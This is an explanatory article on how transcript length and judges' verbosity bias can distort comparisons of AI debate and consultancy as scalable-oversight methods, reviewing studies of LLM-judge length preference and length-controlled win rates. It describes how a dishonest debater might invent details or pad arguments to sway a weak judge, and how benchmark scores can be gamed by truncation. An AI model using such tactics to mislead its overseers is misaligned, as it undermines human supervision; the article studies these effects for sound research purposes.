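# Transcript length and verbosity bias in comparisons of AI debate and consultancy

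## Debate, consultancy and the ways length can distort a comparison

Debate and consultancy are procedures for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an artificial intelligence (AI) system that knows more than the person or model checking its answers. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. In a consultancy, a single system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Experimenters run both procedures on questions with known answers and compare judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the correct answer. Judges are often more accurate with debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the comparison, using people in place of the AI systems. Its judges were right in 84% of debates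 and 74% of consultancies.

Length could also explain a gap like that. Within a single debate, a judge may favour whichever side wrote more, as many language-model judges do. Between the two protocols, the judge of a debate may have more to read, because a debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one. These problems need different remedies, because a word limit on each debater keeps the two sides roughly equal in length but leaves the whole debate twice as long as a consultancy under the same limit. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran one of their rounds of human judging specifically to rule out longer transcripts as the reason debate wins.

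### The protocols

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems through zero-sum debate. Two agents state their answers and then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They expected debates to be short. In their example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, instead of covering every consideration, so the design takes the judge's limited reading time into account.

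Consultancy came later, as a baseline without the opposing debater. Michael and colleagues had their consultant defend the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer the other half, and the judge had to decide which it was. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that uses people's ratings of a model's outputs as its reward. Raters who cannot tell true answers from false ones will reward a model for sounding right. The even split also gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate, where exactly one of the two speakers is right.

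That even split makes consultancy a weak baseline, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They also study open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. *Confirmation bias* (2025) places consultancy among set-ups that could induce automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine's advice. In another variant, double consultancy, the judge hears from two consultants who argue for opposing answers and never respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, compare debate with double consultancy to measure what refutation contributes.

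### The hidden story

Much of the evidence comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts that average 5,159 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read the whole text first. To find the difficult questions, the researchers gave other workers 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. The questions that most of these workers got wrong form the HARD subset, about half of the dataset. When new readers had the full text and no time limit, their majority answer was correct on 89.1% of the HARD questions. In 81.3% of the ratings for these questions, readers thought that answering correctly required at least a long paragraph or two of context.

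Debate researchers turn this into a test of oversight by letting the debaters or the consultant read the whole story while hiding it from the judge. The judge sees only the question, two of the four answers (the correct one and the most tempting wrong one) and whatever the speakers write. The stories are usually old science fiction from Project Gutenberg, an archive of public-domain books, because judges are unlikely to know the plots. Judges did start out nearly undecided in 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

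Speakers may quote the story, and the interface marks quotations that match the text word for word. Marked quotations are the only part of the transcript the judge can take as fact. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer is right.

This arrangement makes length unusually hard to interpret, because each extra line may reveal part of the missing story. Michael and colleagues observe that if debates could go on forever, the debaters could reveal the entire text and the judge would no longer be a non-expert. They therefore penalized the judge slightly for each additional round. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gains in hidden-passage experiments come from evidence retrieval rather than better checking of arguments. In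 their own code and logic tasks, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer.

### Counting the text

Length can mean several things in these experiments. Argument length is how much one speaker writes in one turn, and the number of rounds sets how many turns each speaker gets. Transcript length is everything the judge reads, across all speakers and rounds, sometimes including the judge's own questions. The amount of quoted evidence is a separate measure, and a longer transcript can contain less of it. For example, a speaker who writes 150 words of assertion gives the judge less of the story than one who uses 60 words for a well-chosen quotation.

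The length that speakers actually write, here called realised length, can also differ from the limit. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) describes QuALITY debates in which the prompts set a limit of 100 words but the experimenters did not enforce it. Where the judge decides when to stop, as in the study by Michael and colleagues, the number of rounds also depends on how the session goes.

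If every session lasts three rounds and every speaker uses the full 150 words per turn, two debaters together produce 900 words, while a single consultant produces 450.

| Three-round session | Words per turn | Words for each speaker | Whole transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 150 | 450 | 900 |
| Speaker-matched consultancy | 150 | 450 | 450 |
| Total-matched consultancy | 300 | 900 | 900 |

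A comparison is speaker-matched if every speaker has the same word limit per turn, and total-matched if both transcripts have the same total word limit. Over *R* rounds, a debate with a limit of *d* words per turn can hold up to 2*Rd* words, and a consultancy with a limit of *c* words per turn can hold up to *Rc*. Matching the totals requires *c* = 2*d*, while matching the speakers requires *c* = *d*, so no positive limit does both when the number of rounds is the same. If the debate has three rounds of 150-word turns, doubling the consultancy to six rounds gives both transcripts 900 words, but all of the consultancy's words still come from one side, and the judge has more chances to ask questions.

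Speaker-matching gives the consultant the same word limit as each debater, so a judge's preference for long arguments should affect each speech equally, but the judge reads half as much in consultancy as in debate. Total-matching equalizes how much the judge reads, but it gives the consultant twice as many words as each debater to make a case. Michael et al. and Khan et al. doubled the consultant's limit, while Kenton et al. gave every speaker the same limit. Double consultancy has two speakers, so it can match debate on both measures, but it changes the baseline because the judge now hears a case for both answers.

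Some researchers still use speaker-matching, which gives each speaker the same word limit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) limited debaters and consultants to 100 words a turn for three rounds, which allows 600 words of argument in a debate and 300 in a consultancy. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of those who saw a consultancy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate judges had read an opponent's rebuttals and twice as much argument, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. The longer debate transcripts did not help every judge. Among model judges with no belief instilled beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy went from 84.85% to 90.40% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop just short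 of statistical significance.

### What a length preference does to a consultancy

A consultancy judge accepts or rejects the consultant's answer. Accepting is right if the consultant has the correct answer and wrong otherwise. Khan and colleagues therefore compute consultancy accuracy as the mean of two figures, one for each assignment. Write *A* for the judge's acceptance rate when the consultant is correct and *B* for the acceptance rate when the consultant is incorrect:

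accuracy = ½ × (*A* + 1 − *B*)

Longer arguments can make consultants more persuasive without changing the judge's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a judge accepts 90% of correct consultants and 50% of incorrect ones. If the two kinds are equally common, accuracy is the average of the share of correct consultants accepted and the share of incorrect ones rejected, which is ½ × (0.90 + 0.50), or 70%. If the consultants then write more, and the judge's liking for long arguments raises both acceptance rates by five points, to 95% and 55%, accuracy is ½ × (0.95 + 0.45), which is still 70%. But the consultants' win rate, the share of cases in which the judge picks the consultant's answer whether it is right or wrong, rises from 70% to 75%.

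The cancellation requires both rates to rise by the same number of points, and there is no strong reason to expect that, since a rate already at 90% has little room to rise. It may be more realistic to assume that length multiplies the odds of acceptance by a constant, say 2.7, which adds about 1 to the logarithm of the odds. Then 90% becomes 96%, 50% becomes 73%, and accuracy drops from 70% to about 61%. The effect is reversed for a suspicious judge. If the acceptance rates start at 50% and 10%, which also give 70% accuracy, the same multiplier raises them to 73% and 23%, and accuracy rises to about 75%. A preference for length alone can therefore lower or raise accuracy in consultancy, depending on whether the judge was initially too trusting or too wary.

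The experiments suggest that judges trust consultants too much. Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy raised judges' agreement with the model proposing the answer, whether or not the answer was correct. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. If judges are typically this trusting, a total-matched design, which doubles what the consultant may write, could lower consultancy accuracy and make debate look better by comparison. Matching total transcript length gives judges the same amount to read in both protocols, but it biases the comparison if longer speeches persuade judges regardless of their merit.

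The even assignment of answers matters too. If the consultant is correct in a share *s* of cases, accuracy becomes *sA* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *B*), and an equal rise of *x* points in both acceptance rates changes it by (2*s* − 1)*x*. This change is zero when *s* = ½, but usually not in open consultancy. The model that Kenton and colleagues used chose the correct answer on 88% of their questions with a hidden article. With that share and the invented acceptance rates above, moving from 90% and 50% to 95% and 55% raises accuracy from 85.2% to 89.0%, although the judge has become no better at telling right from wrong. Plain accuracy also rewards a judge who defaults to one verdict, so Elasky and colleagues, whose proposers choose their own answers too, use macro-F1 as their main measure instead. This score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and on incorrect answers.

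### What it does to a debate

In a debate the judge compares two texts, so a taste for length acts on the difference between them. A simple model gives the chance that the correct side wins as

P(correct side wins) = logistic(*a* + *b* × length difference)

where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*), a curve that turns any number into a probability. The term *a* stands for the advantage that the correct side has at equal length, and *b* for the strength of the judge's preference. The length difference is positive if the correct side wrote more. The curve has the same shape as the one behind Elo ratings, the skill scores from chess that Khan and colleagues fit to debaters' wins and losses, and on their scale one unit inside the brackets is worth about 174 rating points.

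These numbers are again made up. If *a* = 1.5 and length has no effect, the correct side wins about 82% of the time. If instead one side in each debate writes enough more to shift the total by 1, and a coin toss decides which side that is, half of the debates have a total of 2.5, where the correct side wins 92% of the time, and half have a total of 0.5, where it wins 62%. The average is about 77%, so length lowers the judge's accuracy even though it is unrelated to which side is correct.

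Random length differences lower the accuracy of a judge who does better than chance at equal length, because the curve flattens as accuracy rises. In this example, extra words for the correct side raise accuracy by about 11 points, while the same number of extra words for the wrong side lower it by nearly 20. If the judge does worse than chance at equal length, random length differences raise accuracy towards 50%.

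Accuracy in this model depends heavily on how much the debaters' lengths differ. If a strict limit cuts the random effect to plus or minus 0.3, accuracy rises back above 81%. If looser limits let the gap between speakers double, the effect might grow to plus or minus 2, and accuracy would fall to about 67%. Doubling both debaters' words doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the two sides stay equal in length.

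A judge's preference for length can raise accuracy if the correct side tends to write more. A debater with the correct answer may find more in the story to quote and so write more. If the correct side were longer in every debate by enough to add 1, accuracy would be 92%, and a judge who simply preferred long text would appear discerning. Regression corrections for length try to estimate *b* and remove its contribution.

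A preference for the longer side does not easily explain debate's lead over consultancy. When lengths vary at random and the judge does better than chance, the preference lowers debate accuracy. It could still produce the lead if it lowered consultancy accuracy more, or if correct debaters happened to write more. The amount of text could also explain the lead. Two speakers at 150 words a turn may show the judge more of the story than one speaker does, which could help even an unbiased judge.

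### When more text ought to help

Verbosity bias is a preference for longer text when the extra length adds nothing of value. Extra length often does add something, as in Irving and colleagues' only experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. The judge was more accurate with six pixels than with four, both with and without debate. This isn't a bias, because each revealed pixel gives the judge accurate information about the image.

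In the formulas, useful evidence widens the gap between the two acceptance rates in a consultancy, whereas a preference for length raises both. If the evidence in longer arguments moved the rates from 90% and 50% to 92% and 40% (again, invented figures), accuracy would rise from 70% to 76%. In a debate, evidence raises *a*, and raising *a* from 1.5 to 2 increases accuracy from 82% to 88% even when both sides write the same amount. An experiment can distinguish evidence from bias if it splits its consultancy results by assignment, but not if it reports only overall accuracy.

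Prose mixes evidence with padding in a way that pixels do not. Khan and colleagues tried to separate the two on QuALITY, with a language model as the judge. The judge was least accurate when the speakers could only argue, since a speaker with the wrong answer could then lie more easily. It was more accurate when they could both argue and quote the story, and most accurate when they could only quote. The pattern held in debate and in consultancy. Two 900-word transcripts can therefore give a judge very different amounts of evidence, depending on how many of those words come from the story.

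## How strongly language-model judges favour longer text

In the simple model of a debate, *b* is the strength of the judge's preference for the longer side. Researchers can estimate *b* without running any debates. Most of their estimates come from asking language models to pick the better of two chatbot answers to the same question. Longer answers are often better, so a test of verbosity bias has to make one answer longer without improving it, or find pairs in which one answer is already longer but no better.

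### Ways of separating length from quality

The most direct test of this bias is to pad an answer and see whether a judge prefers the longer version. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding anything new, and placed the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude nearly always failed, and GPT-4 seldom did.

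Saito and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 agreed with people's choices more often when people had preferred the longer answer. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, describe this as a tendency to favour longer answers of comparable quality. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second has a length bias of 20 percentage points.

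Another approach uses pairs that raters scored as equally good. A judge with no preference for length should pick the longer answer about as often as the shorter one. *AudioJudge* (2025) applies this test to models that judge spoken chatbot answers, and all of them preferred the longer answer (p < 0.01). Ties are coarse ratings, though, so the longer answer in a tied pair may still be slightly more useful. Ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias did not change the ranking of the competing systems.

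Researchers can check padding tests by also cutting a complete answer short and having the judge compare the two versions. A good judge should prefer the longer one. A judge that ignores padding but still picks complete answers over truncated ones is responding to content.

### Expanded and truncated answers

Soumik (2026) ran both tests on the same five judges in *Judging the Judges*. In one test, a model answered 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. It wrote a short answer to each (64 words on average) and an expanded version (178 words) that elaborated without adding facts. Judges could declare a tie, and an unbiased judge should have done so. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. For example, a judge that never declares a tie and picks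 the longer answer 72% of the time scores +0.44. In the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 complete answers from an average of 485 words to 182.

| Judge | Bias, plain prompt | Bias, step-by-step reasoning | Bias, reasoning with rubric and swapped order | Complete answer preferred to truncated one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
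| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With a plain prompt, three judges preferred the longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones. All five usually recognized a complete answer. The sample is small, and chance could easily produce Claude's score of −0.12, which is a net difference of six pairs out of 50. Chance could not easily produce the larger scores for Llama and Gemini Pro.

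When Soumik asked GPT-4o and Claude to reason step by step before deciding, GPT-4o moved from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers, and Claude no longer leaned towards shorter ones. The rubric may have added to the effect, since it includes scores for completeness and depth of reasoning, but GPT-4o's preference for longer answers increased with step-by-step reasoning alone. A debate experiment whose judge reasons first could therefore have a stronger bias towards longer text than the plain-prompt figures suggest.

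The test has a flaw that affects all of these scores. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the longer answer in them was the original. The runs date from April to June 2025, and all five judges are now old models.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on most of these judges. On the same scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 and Claude +0.68 for preferring an answer with headings and lists to the same content in plain prose. If the longer answers in an ordinary dataset also have more formatting, researchers can easily mistake one preference for the other.

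### How often padding overturns a verdict

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, a framework that tests judges for twelve kinds of bias by altering the material and checking whether the verdict changes. To test for verbosity bias, they used 500 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a fairly good answer to each question and a worse one with complete reasoning, then lengthened the worse answer while keeping its essential content. Each judge compared the two answers before and after this lengthening.

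The robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stayed the same after padding. It ranged from 88.4% for Qwen2 to 97.7% for GPT-4o, with GPT-4-Turbo at 91.5% and Claude 3.5 at 95.2%. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even without padding, so Ye and colleagues also repeated the comparison on unaltered pairs. Qwen2 kept 99.4% of its verdicts and GPT-4o kept 99.8%. Padding therefore accounts for about 11 percentage points of change in Qwen2's verdicts and 2 in GPT-4o's.

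A robustness rate does not show whether changed verdicts moved towards or away from the longer text. However, Ye and colleagues padded only the worse answer, so a judge that had first chosen the better one could change its choice only towards the longer text. The rates still understate the effect length can have when two answers are close in quality. Ye and colleagues suggest that the clear quality gap in these pairs made the verdicts less likely to change, and robustness fell when they made the padding longer. Some judges became less likely to favour very long answers, while others became more likely to do so.

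Newer judges seem to have almost no bias towards longer answers, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, and correlated each verdict with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge. They conclude that verbosity has become much less of a practical concern, but limit this claim to the single prompt they used. They also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

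A near-zero correlation may not rule out length bias. Two older models in that sample, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003, yet they had the strongest preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. MT-Bench pairs differ in quality as well as length. If the longer answers tend to be slightly worse, this can offset a judge's preference for length and leave the correlation near zero. Padding tests hold the content nearly fixed, so they can expose a preference that matters mainly in close cases. The correlations are also smaller than the sampling error for that many comparisons, about 0.02, so the differences between the 21 judges mean little.

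### When several judges discuss a verdict

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a panel of judges catches padding that a single judge misses, using the padding method from CALM. One model scored two answers, a second criticized its judgment, and the first then kept or revised its verdict. The critic's prompt encouraged disagreement. The first model's verdict after three rounds was final. The paper measured consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when one answer was padded.

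Consistency fell by 3.5 to 13 percentage points after the first round of discussion, in all nine pairings of judge and critic and on both datasets. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was both judge and critic on MT-Bench, consistency fell from 73.6% to 65.4%, and two more rounds raised it only to 65.8%. With DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, it fell from 74.6% to 68.7%. Ma and colleagues conclude that discussion amplifies bias.

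Another explanation, which fits the figures about as well, is that discussion makes verdicts less repeatable, so more of them would change even if the answers stayed the same. Ye and colleagues could separate the two effects because they ran the same comparison twice without padding, but the main results of Ma and colleagues have no such baseline. Consistency also fell when they swapped the order of the answers, added a claim about majority opinion, or asked the judge to solve the task first, as would be expected if discussion made verdicts less stable in general.

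Panels did better when several models judged independently, without discussion, and a meta-judge read their judgments before giving its own. GPT-4o-mini kept 71.6% of its MT-Bench verdicts when answers were padded if it judged alone, and 76.2% as meta-judge over four models. The gain did not extend to the other dataset, where the share of verdicts it kept fell from 78.9% alone to 76.8% as meta-judge.

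These discussions have little in common with debate as a method of oversight except the name. The models argued about which of two finished answers deserved the higher score, and the model that made the final decision had taken part in the argument, which the judge in an oversight debate does not do.

### Long wrong answers against short right ones

Debate experiments use questions with a correct answer, so the most relevant tests compare a short right answer with a long wrong one. *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) did this with word problems that need no calculation because the question already states the answer. It paired about 100 wrong answers, in which ChatGPT had calculated needlessly, with single-sentence right answers. As a judge, ChatGPT consistently preferred the long wrong answers. GPT-4 chose the short right answer in 61%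 of cases and the long wrong one in 34%. The short answers contained no reasoning, so the judges may have favoured visible reasoning as much as length.

A judge could also pass such a test just by preferring short answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a benchmark that guards against this by also pairing long correct answers with short wrong ones.

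Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, assembled their own answers to factual questions. Each answer had the same number of statements, which could be true or false. They added authoritative-sounding elaboration with no content to about half of the answers, regardless of how many errors those answers contained. Each judge compared all the pairs in a set of 30 answers, five of which were entirely true. They then ranked the answers by the judge's verdicts and counted how many of those five ranked at the top.

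Llama 3.1 8B ranked only half of the fully correct answers in its top five, and GPT-4o-mini ranked 56% of them there. Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, ranked all five fully correct answers in their top five. This is good evidence against a large bias towards longer text in those seven models, but Xu and colleagues tested each of them on only one to three sets of answers.

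Their estimate of the preference has the same form as *b*. For Llama 3.1 8B it was +1.78, meaning an elaborated answer beats a plain one of equal quality about 86% of the time. For GPT-5.1 it was +0.14, or about 53%. The invented debate judge from earlier picked the correct side 82% of the time at equal length. If only the wrong side elaborated, a preference as strong as Llama's would cut that to 43%, and one as strong as GPT-5.1's would cut it to 80%.

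The judges favoured answers that appeared substantial. In a separate check using pairs of answers with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time, but obvious filler counted against an answer. A word count therefore captures only part of this bias, because two equally long speeches can differ in how substantial they sound.

Xu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar, a collection of answer pairs with human verdicts. Some pairs contain a worse answer designed to look attractive. In one group of these, the judge chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of cases. It agreed with the human verdict on 58% of pairs in that group. On ordinary pairs, it chose the longer answer about as often as it should have and agreed with people 94% of the time. Debate is closer to the pairs with a deliberately attractive worse answer,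 since the debater with the wrong answer is trying to make it look right.

Training can reverse the preference. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. For school mathematics problems, it compared wrong answers averaging 184 words with right answers that were either concise, averaging 171 words, or verbose, averaging 477. An older model performed at chance when the right answer was concise but chose the right answer at a high rate when it was verbose. Several newer models did worse when the right answer was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and may have overcorrected. Reward models give scores instead of reading instructions and delivering verdicts, so the result may not carry over to prompted judges, but it shows that later models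 are not always neutral about length.

A bias toward longer text is especially harmful when models' output length is not limited. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that two reasoning models' wrong solutions were longer than their correct ones on both mathematics datasets it covers. For one model on the harder dataset, wrong solutions averaged about 6,100 tokens and correct ones about 2,460. Question difficulty probably explains much of the gap, because hard questions tend to produce both long attempts and errors.

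### From chat answers to debate

Word limits leave a length preference much less to act on in a debate than in Soumik's test, where the longer answers had nearly three times as many words as the shorter ones. The prompt that Khan and colleagues gave their debaters adds some pressure against padding too. It tells debaters that repeating quotations brings no advantage, and to point it out when an opponent offers none. A chatbot answer has no opponent to expose its filler. (Khan and colleagues also tested length directly, by letting debaters with limits of 100, 200 and 300 words compete.)

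Hiding the story from the judge could instead strengthen its preference for longer text. A judge in a QuALITY debate can verify only the marked quotations, whereas a judge of a mathematics answer can, in principle, check the working. The debate judge may therefore rely more on how thorough an argument sounds. None of the padding tests measures this effect, because their judges saw the same question as the model that answered it.

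Weak judges are also more likely to be misled by length. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains pairs with a known correct answer in which length is almost no guide to correctness, since right answers average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561. On these pairs, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right answer 96% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 66%. If extra length on the wrong side shifted the total in the debate formula by 1 for both judges, Gemini's accuracy would fall to about 91% and Llama's to about 42%. Researchers deliberately use weak judges in scalable oversight experiments, so results from the strongest current models offer limited reassurance about these experiments.

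The test closest to debate in this group is *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), in which a judge chooses between a true answer and a persuasive false one under limits from 30 to 300 words. For most models, confident wrong verdicts were least likely at 90 to 120 words. Above that, the risk rose again for Mistral 7B but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. The paper suggests that very short answers give the judge too little information and very long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Because the test varies how much text the judge reads, it is more relevant to the length of whole transcripts than to a preference for the longer side.

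Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. A preference for the longer side is therefore an unlikely cause of the drop in its accuracy that Carro and colleagues found after debates with 100-word turns.

The tests are much less informative about consultancy, because nearly all of them ask a judge to choose between two texts. A preference between two chatbot answers does not show how extra length would affect whether a judge accepts a correct or incorrect consultant. The model judges in these studies are also not a substitute for the people who judged many of the main debate experiments.

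## The length-controlled win rate and what it can correct

Researchers who know that a judge favours length can try to correct for this preference in results they already have. The best-known correction comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo as judge compares the tested model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model (also GPT-4 Turbo) and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. Developers could raise it just by making a model write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

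### The regression

Their method is a logistic regression with a term for the model, a term for length and a term for the instruction. With a fixed baseline, it simplifies to

P(tested model wins) = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d*/*s*) + *ψ* × *γ*)

The model term *θ* is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, like *a* in the debate formula. In the length term, *d* is the tested answer's length minus the baseline answer's length, *s* is the standard deviation of these differences, and *φ* is the strength of the judge's preference, like *b*. The tanh function flattens out as it approaches 1, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a difference of two counts as 0.96, and further length adds almost nothing. In the instruction term, *γ* is how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* lets the tested model's advantage vary with that difficulty.

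Dubois and colleagues estimate *γ* from the results of more than 120 models together, then fit the other three numbers separately for each model. A model's answers are longer than the baseline's on some instructions and shorter on others, and *φ* captures how far its wins follow that difference. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the instructions:

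length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic(*θ* + *ψ* × *γ*)

Suppose that *φ* is 1, that the two models are equally good on some instruction, and that the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The full formula gives the tested model a 68% chance of winning, compared with 50% without the length term.

### What the correction changed

To see how easily developers could game the benchmark, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the verbose one. With length control, these rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The spread across concise, standard and verbose prompts, measured as a normalized standard deviation, fell from about 25% to 10%.

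A metric could become this stable by ignoring things that people value, so they also compared its rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control, which is moderate evidence of an improvement (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favor long answers, but that would tend to lower the correlation after length control.

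The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and leave its good ones at full length. The short answers would almost always lose, the regression would attribute those losses to their length, and the predicted win rate at equal length would be much too high. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They added a small penalty on *φ*, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before it attributes them to length, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 12.2%. The same error can occur without cheating if a speaker's weak arguments happen to be short.

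They also tried simpler corrections. One averages the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate where it wrote less. The truncation trick raised this average by 40.8 points. The method also needs enough answers of both kinds, and some models would leave one group nearly empty because chatbots differ so much in length. Borisov and colleagues measured how far 76 chatbots overshot the shortest sufficient answer, and the median excess varied by an order of magnitude.

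*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* corrects reward model scores for length without assuming a particular curve relating score to length. It estimates the typical score of answers of about the same length and subtracts the part due to length. Across 33 reward models, this raised performance on a standard benchmark by 3.11 points on average.

### Length or information

All of these methods try to remove the effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) argues that judges mostly respond to the information in longer answers. It splits the quality a judge sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable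 the answer is given the instruction.

In one test, they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled the length but added no information, and the GPT-4 judge preferred the original. An answer full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. When they asked for detail but nothing irrelevant, the detailed answer beat the ordinary one, while a concise answer lost to the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o-mini rewarded elaboration and punished obvious filler. However, a debater can also add information mass by inventing a specific, surprising detail, so information mass is not the same as useful information.

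Hu and colleagues propose matching answers by length before the comparison instead of adjusting for length afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five baseline answers to each instruction, written by GPT-4 to fit ranges of 0–200 words, 200–400 words and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares each tested answer with the baseline answer in the same length range. They also scored each set of baseline answers against GPT-4's ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

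| Range requested | Average words | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Length control removes most of the trend up to about 700 words. At 913 words, however, the length-controlled win rate drops 18 points to 36.2%. Hu and colleagues think that very long answers become less consistent, which would explain why the ordinary win rate also falls slightly, but not a drop this large. Nearly all of these answers must be much longer than the ones they are compared with, so the regression has few pairs of similar length from which to predict a result at equal length.

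They also had 25 people who work with language models compare the answers. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three prompts, the last of which is a request for detail, relevance and logic.

| Prompt | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched baseline | Judge, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
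| Quality | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable because it differs from people's preferences by up to 24 points, while AdapAlpaca is within about one point. This comparison is unfair, because length control is supposed to give a different result from preferences between answers of unequal length. People's votes with a length-matched baseline are a better standard, and by that standard the length-controlled win rate for GPT-4 is off by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The criticism is stronger for other models. With a length-matched baseline, people gave concise answers from Llama 3 70B a win rate of 7.2% and those from Qwen1.5 72B 8.6%, while the length-controlled figures were 25.7% and 31.0%. Concise answers are rarely longer than the original baseline's, so here too the regression had to predict results for lengths with little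 data.

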